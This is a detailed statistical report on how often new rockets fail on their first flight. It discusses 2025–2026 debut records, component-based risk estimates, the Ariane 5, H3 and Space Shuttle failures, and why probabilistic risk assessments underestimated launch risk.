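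Spectrum's first flight failed by the standard that matters to a customer, which is whether the rocket can put a satellite into orbit, though it may well have taught Isar what the company hoped to learn. If analysts accepted each company's own verdict, they could not compare rockets. Spectrum's second launch, on 5 September 2026, reached orbit, according to *Private German rocket makes history, reaches orbit from European soil* (Wall, 2026).

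### The debuts of 2025 and 2026

Between January 2025 and 5 December 2026, 14 new types of rocket made their first attempt to reach orbit. Five failed (36%, with a 90% interval of 19% to 57%). This count excludes Starship, a special case, and new versions of existing rockets.

| Year | Reached orbit | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | New Glenn (US), Zhuque-3 and Long March 12A (China) | Spectrum (Germany), Eris (Australia), HANBIT-Nano (South Korea) |
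| 2026, to 5 December | Kinetica 2, Long March 10B, Long March 12B and Pallas-1 (China), Soyuz-5 (Russia), Vikram-1 (India) | Ceres-2 and Tianlong-3 (China) |

Rocket Lab's Neutron and RFA One, from the German company Rocket Factory Augsburg, have not flown. Payload (2026) listed Neutron among the debuts planned for the year, and in July *Rocket Report* gave August as the date for RFA One's first flight. Almost two years earlier, an RFA One first stage had caught fire during an engine test on the ground. That accident does not appear in the flight record because the FAA's 2005 guide excludes failures on the pad if the rocket never lifts off.

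Five of the 14 rockets came from developers that had never reached orbit, and three of those five failed (Isar's Spectrum, Eris from Australia's Gilmour Space and HANBIT-Nano from South Korea's Innospace). Blue Origin's New Glenn and Vikram-1, from India's Skyroot, succeeded. The other nine rockets came from developers that had succeeded before, and two of them failed. These numbers are tiny, but new developers also failed more often in the FAA's counts from 1980 to 2002.

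The failure rate again depends heavily on what counts as "new". Three of the six new types in 2025 failed. Three new versions of existing rockets also flew that year (Long March 8A, Japan's H3-24W and the American Vulcan VC4S), and all three succeeded. Including them lowers the failure rate from one in two to one in three.

The definition of failure matters even more for rockets with reusable boosters. New Glenn, Zhuque-3 and Long March 12A all reached orbit on their first flights, but all three lost the booster they were trying to land. The FAA lists the landing burn among the typical events in a reusable rocket's flight. If success required landing the booster, all six debuts of 2025 would be failures. However, the FAA allows exceptions for damage caused by testing, so it might score these flights more leniently. In July 2026, Long March 10B reached orbit and recovered its booster on its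 first flight.

It can be hard to say which flight was a rocket's first. In June 2024, the first stage of Tianlong-3, a 71-metre rocket built by the Chinese company Space Pioneer, broke loose during a ground test and flew. The FAA's 2005 guide counts an inadvertent lift-off as the start of a flight, so a strict reader could count this as Tianlong-3's first, although only one stage flew and nobody was trying to reach orbit. Space Pioneer then made more than 120 improvements. According to China in Space's *Space Pioneer's Tianlong-3 Fails During Maiden Flight From Jiuquan* (2026), the complete rocket first flew in April 2026 and failed, either late in the first stage's flight or around the time the second stage started.

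SpaceX's Starship raises the same problem on a larger scale. *Starship (finally) reaches orbit* (Foust, 2026) recounts that its first 13 flights were deliberately suborbital and had mixed results. The fourteenth, on 28 September 2026, was the first intended to reach orbit. One of the upper stage's six engines shut down early, and SpaceX announced that Starship would not continue to orbit, but the controllers then decided to continue and the rocket deployed its satellites.

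If a first flight means the first attempt to reach orbit, Starship succeeded, and the record for the two years becomes 5 failures in 15. But SpaceX had learned from 13 earlier flights, just as the builders of Atlas B had learned from a missile. Analysts disagree on how to count those earlier flights. Seradata left four Starship launches out of its 2024 total because they were suborbital, while Payload included two in its count of orbital attempts for early 2025.

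### Have first flights become more reliable?

In 2013, Seradata thought that new rockets had become more likely to work on their first flight. In its table, three of the ten brand-new rockets that had flown since 2000 had failed, compared with eight of the twelve from the 1990s. But if the underlying failure rate had stayed the same, chance alone would produce an improvement at least that large about one time in ten.

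The improvement did not last. Four of the rockets in Slingshot's later table had flown by October 2013, all successfully. Of the other 35, 18 failed, or 51%, almost exactly the rate for 1990 to 2013. Since Spectrum's loss in March 2025, 4 of 12 new types have failed on their first flight. Adding these to Slingshot's total gives 22 failures in 52 first flights since 2010, or 42%, with a 90% interval from 32% to 54%.

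Launches in general have become more reliable over the same decades. The Space Review article put the failure rate for all launches since 1980 at about 6%. In 2024, 8 of 259 launches (3%) failed to reach their correct orbits, according to Seradata. *Satellite statistics*, from Jonathan's Space Pages, lists 330 attempts in 2025, of which 321 reached orbit. Well-tried rockets that fly often make up most of these totals. SpaceX's Falcon rockets alone accounted for more than half of all attempts in the first quarter of 2025.

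First flights show no comparable improvement. The best evidence of improvement is from 2026, when only two of eight new types failed. But if the true failure rate were still one in two, two or fewer of eight first flights would fail about 14% of the time, so one good year is weak evidence. The mix of developers also changes from year to year, and a year with few newcomers would look better even if no developer had improved.

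An improvement in first-flight reliability could go unnoticed for years. If the failure rate fell from one in two to one in three, analysts would need about 54 first flights to have an 80% chance of detecting the change with a one-sided test at the 5% level. At the recent pace of seven new types a year, that many flights would take nearly eight years.

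## What did careful design buy on the first flight?

Established rocket builders' first flights fail at roughly a quarter to half the rate of newcomers', but careful design is only one possible reason. Established builders have also learned from mistakes on earlier rockets, they reuse parts that have already flown, and they usually have more money. No launch record shows how much of the difference comes from careful design alone, though NASA engineers have tried to estimate it.

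### An estimate built from parts

Cross and Vesely found that early flights by experienced developers failed about one time in ten on average. A rocket with more engines has more that can go wrong, so Cross and Vesely also traced each of the 15 failures to a part or event. They then applied the resulting rates to a hypothetical new rocket with three liquid-fuelled engines and two solid-fuel motors at launch, and two more liquid-fuelled engines on its upper stage.

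| Part or event | Failures in early flights | Failure probability of each | Number on the new rocket | Chance that at least one fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avionics (electronics and software) | 2 of 151 | 0.0132 | 1 | 0.0132 |
| First-stage liquid engines | 2 of 203 | 0.0099 | 3 | 0.0293 |
| Solid motors | 1 of 161 | 0.0062 | 2 | 0.0124 |
| Upper-stage liquid engines | 3 of 148 | 0.0203 | 2 | 0.0402 |
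| Stage separation | 3 of 220 | 0.0136 | 1 | 0.0136 |
| Separation of the fairing (the nose cover) | 3 of 149 | 0.0201 | 1 | 0.0201 |
| Steering of the engine nozzles | 1 of 512 | 0.0020 | 7 | 0.0136 |

If each of k identical parts fails with probability p, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For the two upper-stage engines, that is 1 − 0.9797², or 0.0402. Multiplying the seven chances of success and subtracting the result from 1 gives 0.134, or about one failure in 7.5 first flights. This is lower than the last column's sum of 0.142 because the sum counts a flight twice if two things go wrong on it.

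The figure looks more precise than it is. Three failures in 148 upper-stage engines are compatible with a true failure rate from 0.8% to 5% (a 90% interval), and the other rows are based on equally few failures. The multiplication is also valid only if the parts fail independently.

### Credit for flights that never took place

Cross and Vesely then lower the estimate for rockets that deserve more confidence. They treat proven parts and good assurance (the reviews, inspections and tests meant to catch defects) as equivalent to a number of successful flights. Their table shows the estimated failure probability after each number of flights, assuming that none of them fails:

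| Flights | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 0.134 | 0.070 | 0.048 | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.024 | 0.021 | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| One failure in | 7 | 14 | 21 | 28 | 35 | 41 | 48 | 55 | 62 | 68 | 75 |

All eleven probabilities fit the formula

failure probability = 0.147 / (1.094 + n)

where n is the number of flights. A Bayesian observer would reach the same figures by starting at 0.134 and giving that starting estimate about as much weight as one flight. This is why a single success almost halves it. The formula describes what an observer learns from watching successful flights, so using it for a review assumes that passing the review is as informative as flying.

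Analysts give no credit for an average assurance programme. They give ten flights' credit for one that finds and corrects every hidden defect before launch, which lowers the estimate to one failure in 75 flights. Between these extremes, they judge how much credit to give and record their reasons. Two analysts' estimates for the same unflown rocket could therefore differ by up to a factor of ten.

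In their worked example, Cross and Vesely give five flights of credit to the solid motors, the upper-stage engines and the steering for both. The estimate for each upper-stage engine falls from 0.0203 to 0.00245. The total falls from 0.134 to about 0.09, with no credit given to the new first-stage engines, fairing, separation system and avionics. Every credited part had already flown on other rockets, so the reduction reflects the value of inherited parts more than careful design, although Cross and Vesely describe it as credit for assurance. They warn that new technology may fail in ways that no earlier rocket has.

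The credit has a second use, which is to combine flight history with a probabilistic risk assessment, an estimate built up from the failure probabilities of a mature rocket's parts. The formula is

p = (1 − f) × p₀ + f × pₑ

where p₀ is the estimate for the mature design, pₑ is the early-flight estimate, and f is the fraction of the early risk that remains after credit. For the upper-stage engines, f is 0.12. If the assessment put a mature engine at 0.001, the combined estimate would be 0.88 × 0.001 + 0.12 × 0.0203, or 0.0033. More than two-thirds of that comes from the early-flight record, even after five flights of credit.

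### Failing fast or fixing first

According to the FAA's draft circular, vehicles developed under a "fail fast, fail forward" approach generally fail more often on early flights than those from traditional US government programmes, whose developers try to fix weaknesses before the first launch. The FAA gives no counts for the two approaches, so this is closer to expert opinion than to measurement. The comparison also covers only early flights, and a company that accepts a high failure rate on its first few cheap rockets may still end up with a reliable design.

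Careful developers also fall short of the reliability they aim for. According to the same circular, actual reliability is typically far below the intended level until a system is very mature.

Outsiders have trouble measuring how much care went into a rocket. The FAA suggests looking at indirect signs, such as the standards the vehicle met, whether an independent organisation reviewed it and how valuable its payloads were. Payload value is a doubtful guide, because customers put expensive satellites on rockets they already consider reliable.

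Fixing problems before flying can also be slow. Scientific American's *NASA delays Artemis II moon mission after critical test raises issues* (2026) reports that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, acknowledged that the agency's Space Launch System (SLS) flies less often than any other vehicle NASA has designed. More than three years separated its first two launches. After problems before the first launch, engineers tested the hydrogen fuel lines extensively, but one manager said new issues during a fuelling test in February 2026 "caught us off guard".

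### Four careful programmes that succeeded

Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon, worked on its first flight in November 1967. NASA had fired its stages on the ground, and a version of its third stage had already flown on the smaller Saturn IB. On the second flight, in April 1968, two of the second stage's five engines shut down early, and the third stage did not restart. Under the current US definition of failure, Saturn V's record after two flights would be one success and one failure.

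The Space Shuttle offers better evidence of what care can do without inherited parts, because its main engines and large solid boosters were new. NASA put two astronauts on the first flight, in April 1981, after years of engine tests on the ground, and they returned safely. That success did not show that the design was sound, since a faulty booster joint destroyed Challenger on the Shuttle's 25th mission. *Mission Success of U.S. Launch Vehicle Flights from a Propulsion Stage-based Perspective* (Go, Lawrence and colleagues, 2017), a survey of American launches, uses a separate category, "latent error", for successful flights with anomalies that caused no trouble in flight. Many of those flights were Shuttle missions that returned with damaged insulation or tiles.

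Atlas V succeeded on its first flight in August 2002, but its Russian-built main engine and its Centaur upper stage had both flown on Atlas III. SLS, which first flew in November 2022, also owed much to earlier programmes. The four main engines on that flight had already powered Shuttle missions, and Isaacman, quoted by Behind the Black, traced much of the rocket's heritage to the Shuttle era. Even so, the flight exposed problems with the heat shield, batteries and life support of the Orion capsule, according to The Planetary Society's *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?*

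Before the second SLS flight, John Honeycutt, chair of the mission management team, said that new rockets succeed about half the time, according to Scientific American's *NASA says teams are ‘go’ for fresh Artemis II moon launch attempt*. "I think we're in a much better position than that," he added, but gave no figure. The rocket launched four astronauts towards the Moon on 1 April 2026.

Four successes are weak evidence of how much better these programmes were. Even if each rocket had a 28% chance of failing, the rate for experienced developers in the FAA's 2005 guide, all four would succeed about 27% of the time. The four are also famous examples rather than a random sample, and two equally serious programmes lost their first rockets.

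### Ariane 5

In the official inquiry report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, Lions, Lübeck and colleagues (1996) praised the programme's engineering and documentation. ESA noted that tests and reviews had led to thousands of corrections. The rocket still broke up 39 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine, because of a number in software that the rocket did not need.

The software ran on the two guidance units carried over from Ariane 4. Before lift-off, an alignment program in each unit calculated which way was down and which way was north. On Ariane 4, engineers let this program run for about the first 40 seconds of flight so that the launch team could restart quickly after a late hold in the countdown. The team used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same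 software.

A variable called horizontal bias grew with the rocket's horizontal speed. The software converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause an error when converted. They protected four but left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected to keep the processor's workload below 80%. They reasoned that these three either had physical limits or had a large safety margin. That was true of horizontal bias on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast. About 37 seconds after the ignition command, horizontal bias became too large to convert.

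The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error, because its writers had only random hardware failures in mind. The identical backup had already shut down. The active unit sent a diagnostic code to the main computer, which read it as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the force of the air tore it apart.

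The supplier had tested the guidance units under harsher environmental conditions than engineers expected on Ariane 5. Nobody had tested them on Ariane 5's flight path, because the project partners had agreed to leave that path out of the specification. Simulations of the whole flight used a software substitute for the units. Engineers had planned to include the real units but decided against it in 1992, partly because the simulator could not match the units' precision and partly because they regarded the units as already qualified. Lions and colleagues accepted the technical arguments but saw a definite risk in relying on earlier tests or on use in Ariane 4. A simulation run after the accident with the actual flight path reproduced the failure.

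Ariane 4 had the same fault. In terms of Littlewood's formula, the inputs that triggered it had a probability of practically zero on Ariane 4's flight path but were almost certain to occur on Ariane 5's. More successful Ariane 4 flights would have increased confidence without testing those inputs. Lions and colleagues recommended that engineers assume software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct.

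New parts remained a risk even after Ariane 5 had become an established rocket. An upgraded version, Ariane 5 ECA, failed on its first flight in December 2002. According to the summary of the inquiry's findings in *Report on failure of Ariane flight 157* (Rosen, 2003), the nozzle cooling had failed on the Vulcain 2 engine, which was also flying for the first time.

### H3

Japan's H3 rocket failed on its first flight in March 2023, after a decade in development (Spaceflight Now, *Japan’s flagship H3 rocket fails on first test flight*). Its new first-stage engines worked, but the second-stage engine, an improved version of one from the older H-IIA rocket, did not ignite. Flight controllers destroyed the rocket and its three-ton satellite. In *Conclusion of the H3 Launch Vehicle Test Flight No.1 Failure Investigation* (2023), Japan's science ministry, MEXT, blamed an excessive electric current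 but left three possible explanations for it.

Two of these involve the exciter, which produces the spark that lights the engine. Tightly packed components inside it may have short-circuited, or a transistor may have failed after repeated exposure to a voltage above its rated maximum. Japan's space agency, JAXA, had good reason to trust the part. *H3ロケット試験機1号機打上げ失敗原因調査状況* (佐藤 and 岡田, 2023), a JAXA progress report on the investigation, states that 182 exciters of the same design had flown on earlier rockets. Workers had found and corrected insulation defects in some exciters during production, but engineers considered the existing inspections adequate and thought a redesign would be riskier. Factory instruments dating from the part's original development were too coarse to detect the excess voltage.

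The other explanation involves equipment that was new on H3. JAXA had given the second stage two sets of controls to improve reliability, but a fault in one could have disturbed the other through their electrical return lines. Testers forced a fault in one side of a real unit and saw it affect the other side's voltage monitor, though the second side did not fail as it had in flight. *H3ロケット試験機2号機の開発状況について* (布野 and 岡田, 2024) listed measures against all three possible causes, including stronger insulation, X-ray inspection and the removal of a component meant to protect against high voltage.

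By the rule of three, 182 flights without a failure support an upper limit of 1.6% on the exciter's failure probability, so one failure soon afterwards is less surprising than the long record suggests. If the exciter was to blame, H3 also illustrates a weakness of flight credit. Cross and Vesely's five-flight credit would give an upper-stage engine with a good record a failure probability of about one in 400. The estimate for the new first-stage engines was far higher, yet they worked.

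H3 failed again on its seventh flight, in December 2025, when the second-stage engine shut down early during its second burn, according to *Japanese H3 rocket fails during launch of navigation satellite (video)* (2025).

### Deeper review in place of flights

NASA also uses a form of flight credit when it decides which rockets may carry its satellites and probes. Its policy directive NPD 8610.7 (NASA, 2008), revalidated in May 2023, divides rockets into three risk categories. If NASA accepts high risk for a payload, it can use a rocket that has never flown. For its most valuable payloads, it requires a flight record, but it requires fewer flights if its engineers examine the rocket more closely. One route requires 14 consecutive successes of the same configuration. Another requires three successes, two of them in a row, and a much deeper review of the design, manufacturing, tests and flight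 data.

The figure of 14 comes from a calculation like the one behind the rule of three. A rocket that is 95% reliable has a 49% chance of 14 successes in a row (0.95¹⁴), so 14 successes demonstrate 95% reliability with about 50% confidence. At the same confidence, three successes demonstrate only 79% reliability. If both routes are meant to be equally safe, the deeper review has to reduce the failure probability from 21% to 5%, a factor of about four. The policy does not let review replace flight entirely for the most valuable payloads.

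### How large was the benefit?

Three comparisons from the launch record give a rough answer. Each compares newcomers, or the riskiest group of them, with developers or vehicles that had some advantage.

| Comparison | Failures, higher-risk group | Failures, lower-risk group | Ratio of failure rates | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA guide, 1980–2002: developers without and with a successful record | 8 of 11 | 5 of 18 | 2.6 | 1.3–5.2 |
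| FAA draft circular, first two flights: riskiest new operators and all other new operators | 10 of 14 | 9 of 53 | 4.2 | 2.4–7.5 |
| New types, 2025 to 5 December 2026: developers that had never reached orbit and those that had | 3 of 5 | 2 of 9 | 2.7 | 0.8–8.9 |

The intervals compare *a* failures in *n* flights with *c* failures in *m* flights, using a standard error of √(1/*a* − 1/*n* + 1/*c* − 1/*m*) for the logarithm of the ratio. The last interval includes 1, so those 14 flights alone do not show a difference.

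Experience, care and inherited parts may all contribute to these ratios. The FAA mixes experience with inheritance when it groups new operators, because it takes account of both earlier rockets and brand-new engines. In its 2005 guide, it also counts developers as experienced only if they had a fairly reliable earlier rocket, which excludes some companies that were careless or merely unlucky.

Rocket size could also explain part of the gap. The Aerospace Corporation (2019), which advises the US government on space, found that medium-sized rockets had historically been the most reliable. Four of the 11 small rockets in its data failed on their first flight. New companies often begin with small rockets, so some of their failures may be due to the type of rocket. The analysis also found that experience with a rocket family was one of the strongest influences on reliability.

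The newcomers' 73% failure rate is about seven times Cross and Vesely's 10%. But Cross and Vesely included second flights and modified versions of proven rockets, so the difference is better evidence for the value of not starting from scratch than for the value of careful design.

The causes of past failures also suggest a limit to how much careful design can help. Go and colleagues found 52 launches with vehicle errors among 795 American orbital flights from 1980 to 2015. They attributed 35% of the errors to design, 48% to processes such as manufacturing, inspection and software, 6% to weather and 11% to unknown causes. Perfect design alone would have reduced the failure rate by a factor of 1.5, and eliminating every process error as well would have reduced it by a factor of about six. Perfect design might help first flights more, because they probably suffer more from design faults than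 later flights do, but no real programme achieves it.

The most careful programmes may have benefited more, but they have made far too few first flights to establish this. Showing with 95% confidence that such programmes lose no more than 5% of first flights would require 59 first flights in a row without a failure. Saturn V, the Shuttle and SLS made three successful first flights between them, over 55 years.

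## Why were the designers' own predictions too optimistic?

Rocket designers usually calculate a failure probability long before the first launch. For American rockets, the result has typically been between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 200. Guarro (2018) checked such predictions against flight records kept by his employer, the Aerospace Corporation, in *Launch Vehicle Reliability and Risk Metrics*. Of 597 missions since 1981, 37 had failed, or about 1 in 16. Even a failure rate of 1 in 200, the most cautious of the typical predictions, would have meant only about three failures.

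### How a risk assessment works

Designers usually predict reliability with probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates a system's chance of failure from the failure rates of its parts. In a fault tree, analysts start from a disaster, such as the loss of a rocket, and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In an event tree, they start from one fault and work forwards through the safeguards that might contain it. The failure rates come from tests, earlier flights or published handbooks.

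Suppose a small rocket needs its engine, its stage separation and its guidance to work. These are in series, so the flight fails if any one of them fails. The engine fails once in 500 flights and the separation system once in 1,000. A guidance computer fails once in 100 flights, but the rocket carries two, and either can steer it. If the computers fail independently, both fail on one flight in 10,000 (0.01²), and

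failure probability = 1 − (0.998 × 0.999 × 0.9999) = 0.0031

or about 1 in 323. Now suppose there is also a 2% chance that the guidance software contains a design fault that the flight will trigger. Every computer runs the same software, so all of them fail together, as Ariane 5's guidance units did.

| Guidance computers | Predicted failure probability, random failures only | With a 2% chance of a shared design fault |
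|---|---|---|
| One | 0.0130 (1 in 77) | 0.0327 (1 in 31) |
| Two | 0.0031 (1 in 323) | 0.0230 (1 in 43) |
| Three | 0.0030 (1 in 333) | 0.0229 (1 in 44) |

If an analyst leaves out the shared design fault, the second computer appears to remove three-quarters of the risk, and the reported risk for the two-computer rocket is seven times too low. With the fault included, the second computer removes less than a third of the risk, and adding another removes almost no more.

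The Space Shuttle came close to this situation. Richard Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* describes its four identical main computers, which ran the same program and compared results. A fifth, independent computer held only the programs for ascent and descent. In September 1981 the crew of the second mission was using a simulator to practise an emergency landing in Spain with all three main engines out. The last two engines failed about a second apart, before the program had finished preparing for the earlier failure, and all four computers froze. According to Orr (2015), in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, the crew switched to the fifth computer after ten seconds and it worked. The first mission had flown with the same error. Orr puts the chance that the conditions needed to trigger it would occur on that flight at less than 1 in 240.

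Analysts can include failures with a shared cause in the calculation. *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, puts the chance of losing a Shuttle because its electrical power units failed from a shared cause at 1 in 5,510. But analysts first have to think of the cause and then estimate its probability, which is much harder than looking up how often a valve sticks.

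### Where the rocket predictions went wrong

Guarro describes a rocket with a calculated reliability of 0.9975 and an actual success rate of 0.9487. Its designers expected one failure in 400 flights and got about one in 20. With an optional upper stage, the calculated figure was 0.9853 and the actual one 0.875. He doesn't name the rocket, but his sources include an article on Titan IV, a large US Air Force rocket. The 0.875 also matches Titan IV's record of 14 successes in 16 flights with the Centaur upper stage.

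Much of the gap arose because the companies' calculations counted only random part failures and assumed an error-free design. The Air Force set its requirements in terms of "design reliability", which its 2011 definition said included failures that originate in the design. By 2017, the Air Force had explicitly excluded design errors from that definition and made "mission reliability", which includes errors in design and production, its main measure instead.

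The companies also took most of their failure rates from handbooks based on cars and other equipment used on the ground. Those parts are never exposed to the vibration, shock and heat of a launch, which can cause a small defect to destroy a rocket. Cross and Vesely add that risk assessments typically describe a mature vehicle, one in which testing and flights have already removed many early faults.

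Guarro found no evidence that random part failure had caused any of the 37 losses, which were overwhelmingly due to errors in design or production. He defined "random" strictly, excluding any failure in which investigators found a mistake in design, manufacture or launch preparation, and investigators who look hard enough can often find one. But the analysts' calculations covered only random failures, so they would have left out most of the risk even if a few of the losses were random.

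To include the rest, Guarro proposes estimating

probability of failure from an error = P(critical error) × P(every check misses it)

If a team has a one-in-three chance of making a mistake that would end the mission, and its reviews and tests miss one such mistake in ten, the chance of losing the mission to an undetected mistake is 1 in 30. That is far higher than the 1 in 2,000 a handbook might give. Both of the team's numbers are hard to estimate. Guarro suggests starting with general models of human error, then updating the estimate with the team's own inspection records and, eventually, its flight results.

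### The Space Shuttle

Before the Challenger accident in January 1986, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight at 1 in 100,000, while its working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could fly a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The chance of any loss in the first 25 flights would have been 1 in 4,000.

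The managers arrived at their number without a bottom-up calculation. Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* traces it to the 1960s, when NASA assessed the Apollo programme's chance of success at less than 5%. NASA's administrator feared that "the numbers could do irreparable harm" and stopped the work. Apollo then succeeded, which made the method look too pessimistic. The Shuttle needed an assessment because it was due to carry a spacecraft containing plutonium. The first study identified the solid-fuel boosters as the greatest danger, with a launch failure rate of about 1 in 40. NASA disregarded that record and assumed 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000. An internal study at its Johnson Space Center later put the probability of booster failure at 1 in 100,000.

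Feynman preferred to start from the flight record. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 24. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature rockets, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it should be.

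Estimates for the main engines varied just as widely:

| Source | Estimated chance of failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Feynman made his own rough estimate. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously perhaps 16 times, with only three failures in the second half of that time. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so his guess amounts to at least one surprise in 500 engine-missions, not counting the problems engineers already knew about.

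Feynman also criticised how officials used past success. Rubber seals in the booster joints, called O-rings, had eroded on several flights, although the design allowed for no erosion. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam. The bridge is still standing, but it has no safety factor, because it was not supposed to crack. Standards for the engines also slipped. Under civil aviation rules, a cracked turbine blade counted as a failure, but NASA came to count only a completely broken blade, and by that definition no engine had failed.

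Near the end of the Shuttle programme, NASA analysts used 30 years of flight experience to recalculate the risk at each stage, adjusting their latest risk model to match the Shuttle's design at the time. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, relays Florida Today's report that the chance of disaster was 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, the last of which was Challenger's. By 2011 it was 1 in 90. Orr cites a slightly lower figure, 1 in 12, from NASA's published analysis of the first flight.

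These estimates imply 2.6 expected losses in the first 25 flights, and NASA lost one. With that expected number, there would be one loss or none about a quarter of the time, so the flight record is consistent with the reconstruction but doesn't confirm it. If the reconstruction is right, the engineers were too optimistic by a factor of about ten and the managers by a factor of about 10,000.

Ullian's count was available before the accident, and in 1983 an outside analyst, R. K. Weatherwax, used launch data to estimate a risk of about 1 in 35. John Shannon, who managed the Shuttle programme in 2011, said "there was no way to know at the time", but that is fair only for the exact figure.

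### Risk that fell in steps and sometimes rose

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the Shuttle's risk fell in steps rather than gradually with every flight as the growth formulas in the next section suggest. It barely fell during the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. The large improvements followed the losses of Challenger and Columbia, when those causes had become obvious.

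Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, quantify three of the steps. The redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%. In the late 1990s, NASA stopped using Freon to apply insulating foam to the fuel tank because of a government directive. More foam then broke off and hit the spacecraft, raising the total risk by about 80%. Changes made after foam fatally damaged Columbia in 2003 cut the risk by about 35%. Multiplied together, these effects leave 70% of the original risk, so other changes must account for most of the overall ninefold fall.

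A follow-up paper, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013), reports that the risk also rose when NASA disabled the ejection seats, and that an engine upgrade raised it unintentionally. Managers sometimes gave up safety margin for better performance.

### Allowing for uncounted risks

Risk assessments miss what Benjamin and colleagues call "unknown and underappreciated" risks, meaning those that nobody listed and those that were listed with too low a probability. Both Shuttle accidents came from underappreciated risks, since engineers knew beforehand that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the spacecraft.

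The proposed remedy is a safety margin, expressed as the ratio of uncounted risk to known risk. With a ratio of 4, the total risk is five times the known risk.

| System | Suggested ratio | Total risk if analysts calculate 1 in 500 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 125 uses, and risk has levelled off | 0 | 1 in 500 | Shuttle, Atlas, Delta and Soyuz after 125 flights |
| New, but with familiar technology, little time pressure and safety first | About 1 | 1 in 250 | Delta's first 75 flights |
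| New, with moderate time pressure and cost as important as safety, or heavier pressure but safety first | About 2 | 1 in 167 | Atlas's first 75 flights |
| New technology, significant time pressure, and cost or schedule as important as safety | About 4 | 1 in 100 | The Shuttle's first 75 flights |
| New technology, extreme time pressure and safety a much lower priority | Up to 9 | 1 in 50 | Soyuz and Molniya's first 75 flights |

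Benjamin and colleagues consider a failure rate four times the predicted one typical for complex systems with little or no record of use. Nuclear power gives some support for this figure. The first full risk assessment of American reactors, published in 1975, predicted one core meltdown in 20,000 years of reactor operation. By the end of 2012, the world's reactors had suffered three meltdown accidents in 15,080 years of operation, about four times the predicted rate. Two of the three came in the first 4,000 years of operation, when the rate was ten times the prediction.

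The evidence for each row is thin, because most rows depend on one or two programmes. Nobody had done risk assessments for the early Atlas and Soyuz rockets, so Benjamin and colleagues had to infer the known risk from later failure rates. Choosing a row also requires judging how much an organisation really values safety, and few managers would place their own organisation in the last row.

The ratios are also meant only for thorough assessments whose results agree with the record of similar systems. They would not have been enough to correct the predictions that Guarro criticised. Multiplying 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 200 by five gives 1 in 400 and 1 in 40, both well below 1 in 16.

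### What the assessments got right

The best argument for risk assessment is that it helps people decide which risks to tackle first. The early Shuttle study ranked the solid boosters as the top risk, and a booster destroyed Challenger. NASA's mistake was to replace the study's number. In the 2009 assessment, Hamlin and colleagues found that ten kinds of accident made up 74% of the calculated risk. Strikes by tiny meteoroids and orbital debris were the largest, at 31%. NASA had introduced inspection and repair of the heat shield in orbit because of foam damage, and the analysis showed that these measures also protected against such strikes.

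Their total, 1 in 85, agreed well with the two losses in the first 129 flights. But the analysts knew about both losses when they built the model, so the agreement doesn't show that they could have predicted them. Benjamin and colleagues tried to remove that knowledge from the calculation for the first flight. They gave boosters and falling debris the low values that analysts assigned after NASA had fixed the problems, 1 in 1,500 and 1 in 940. The calculated total risk fell from 1 in 12 to 1 in 42, and boosters and debris, which later destroyed Shuttles, looked like minor concerns. Wrong estimates can therefore mislead even people who only need to rank the risks.

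Williams, Ross and Nieberding, in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, started from people and organisations instead of parts. They reviewed 54 failures and serious incidents, mostly in spaceflight, and attributed 87% of the root causes to human factors such as inadequate testing, engineering mistakes and poor communication. Hardware failures made up less than 9%. They then chose 21 launch-vehicle failures from programmes with 359 flights in total, and scored each from 0 to 1 on twelve types of cause. A new vehicle receives scores in the same way, and

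predicted failure probability = past failures with a lower total score / 359

The test case was the Centaur upper stage used on Titan IV. Williams and colleagues scored its development programme at 4.20 out of 12. Sixteen of the 21 failures had scored lower, for a predicted failure rate of 16/359, or 4.46%. The stage actually failed in 1 of 15 attempts, or 6.67%.

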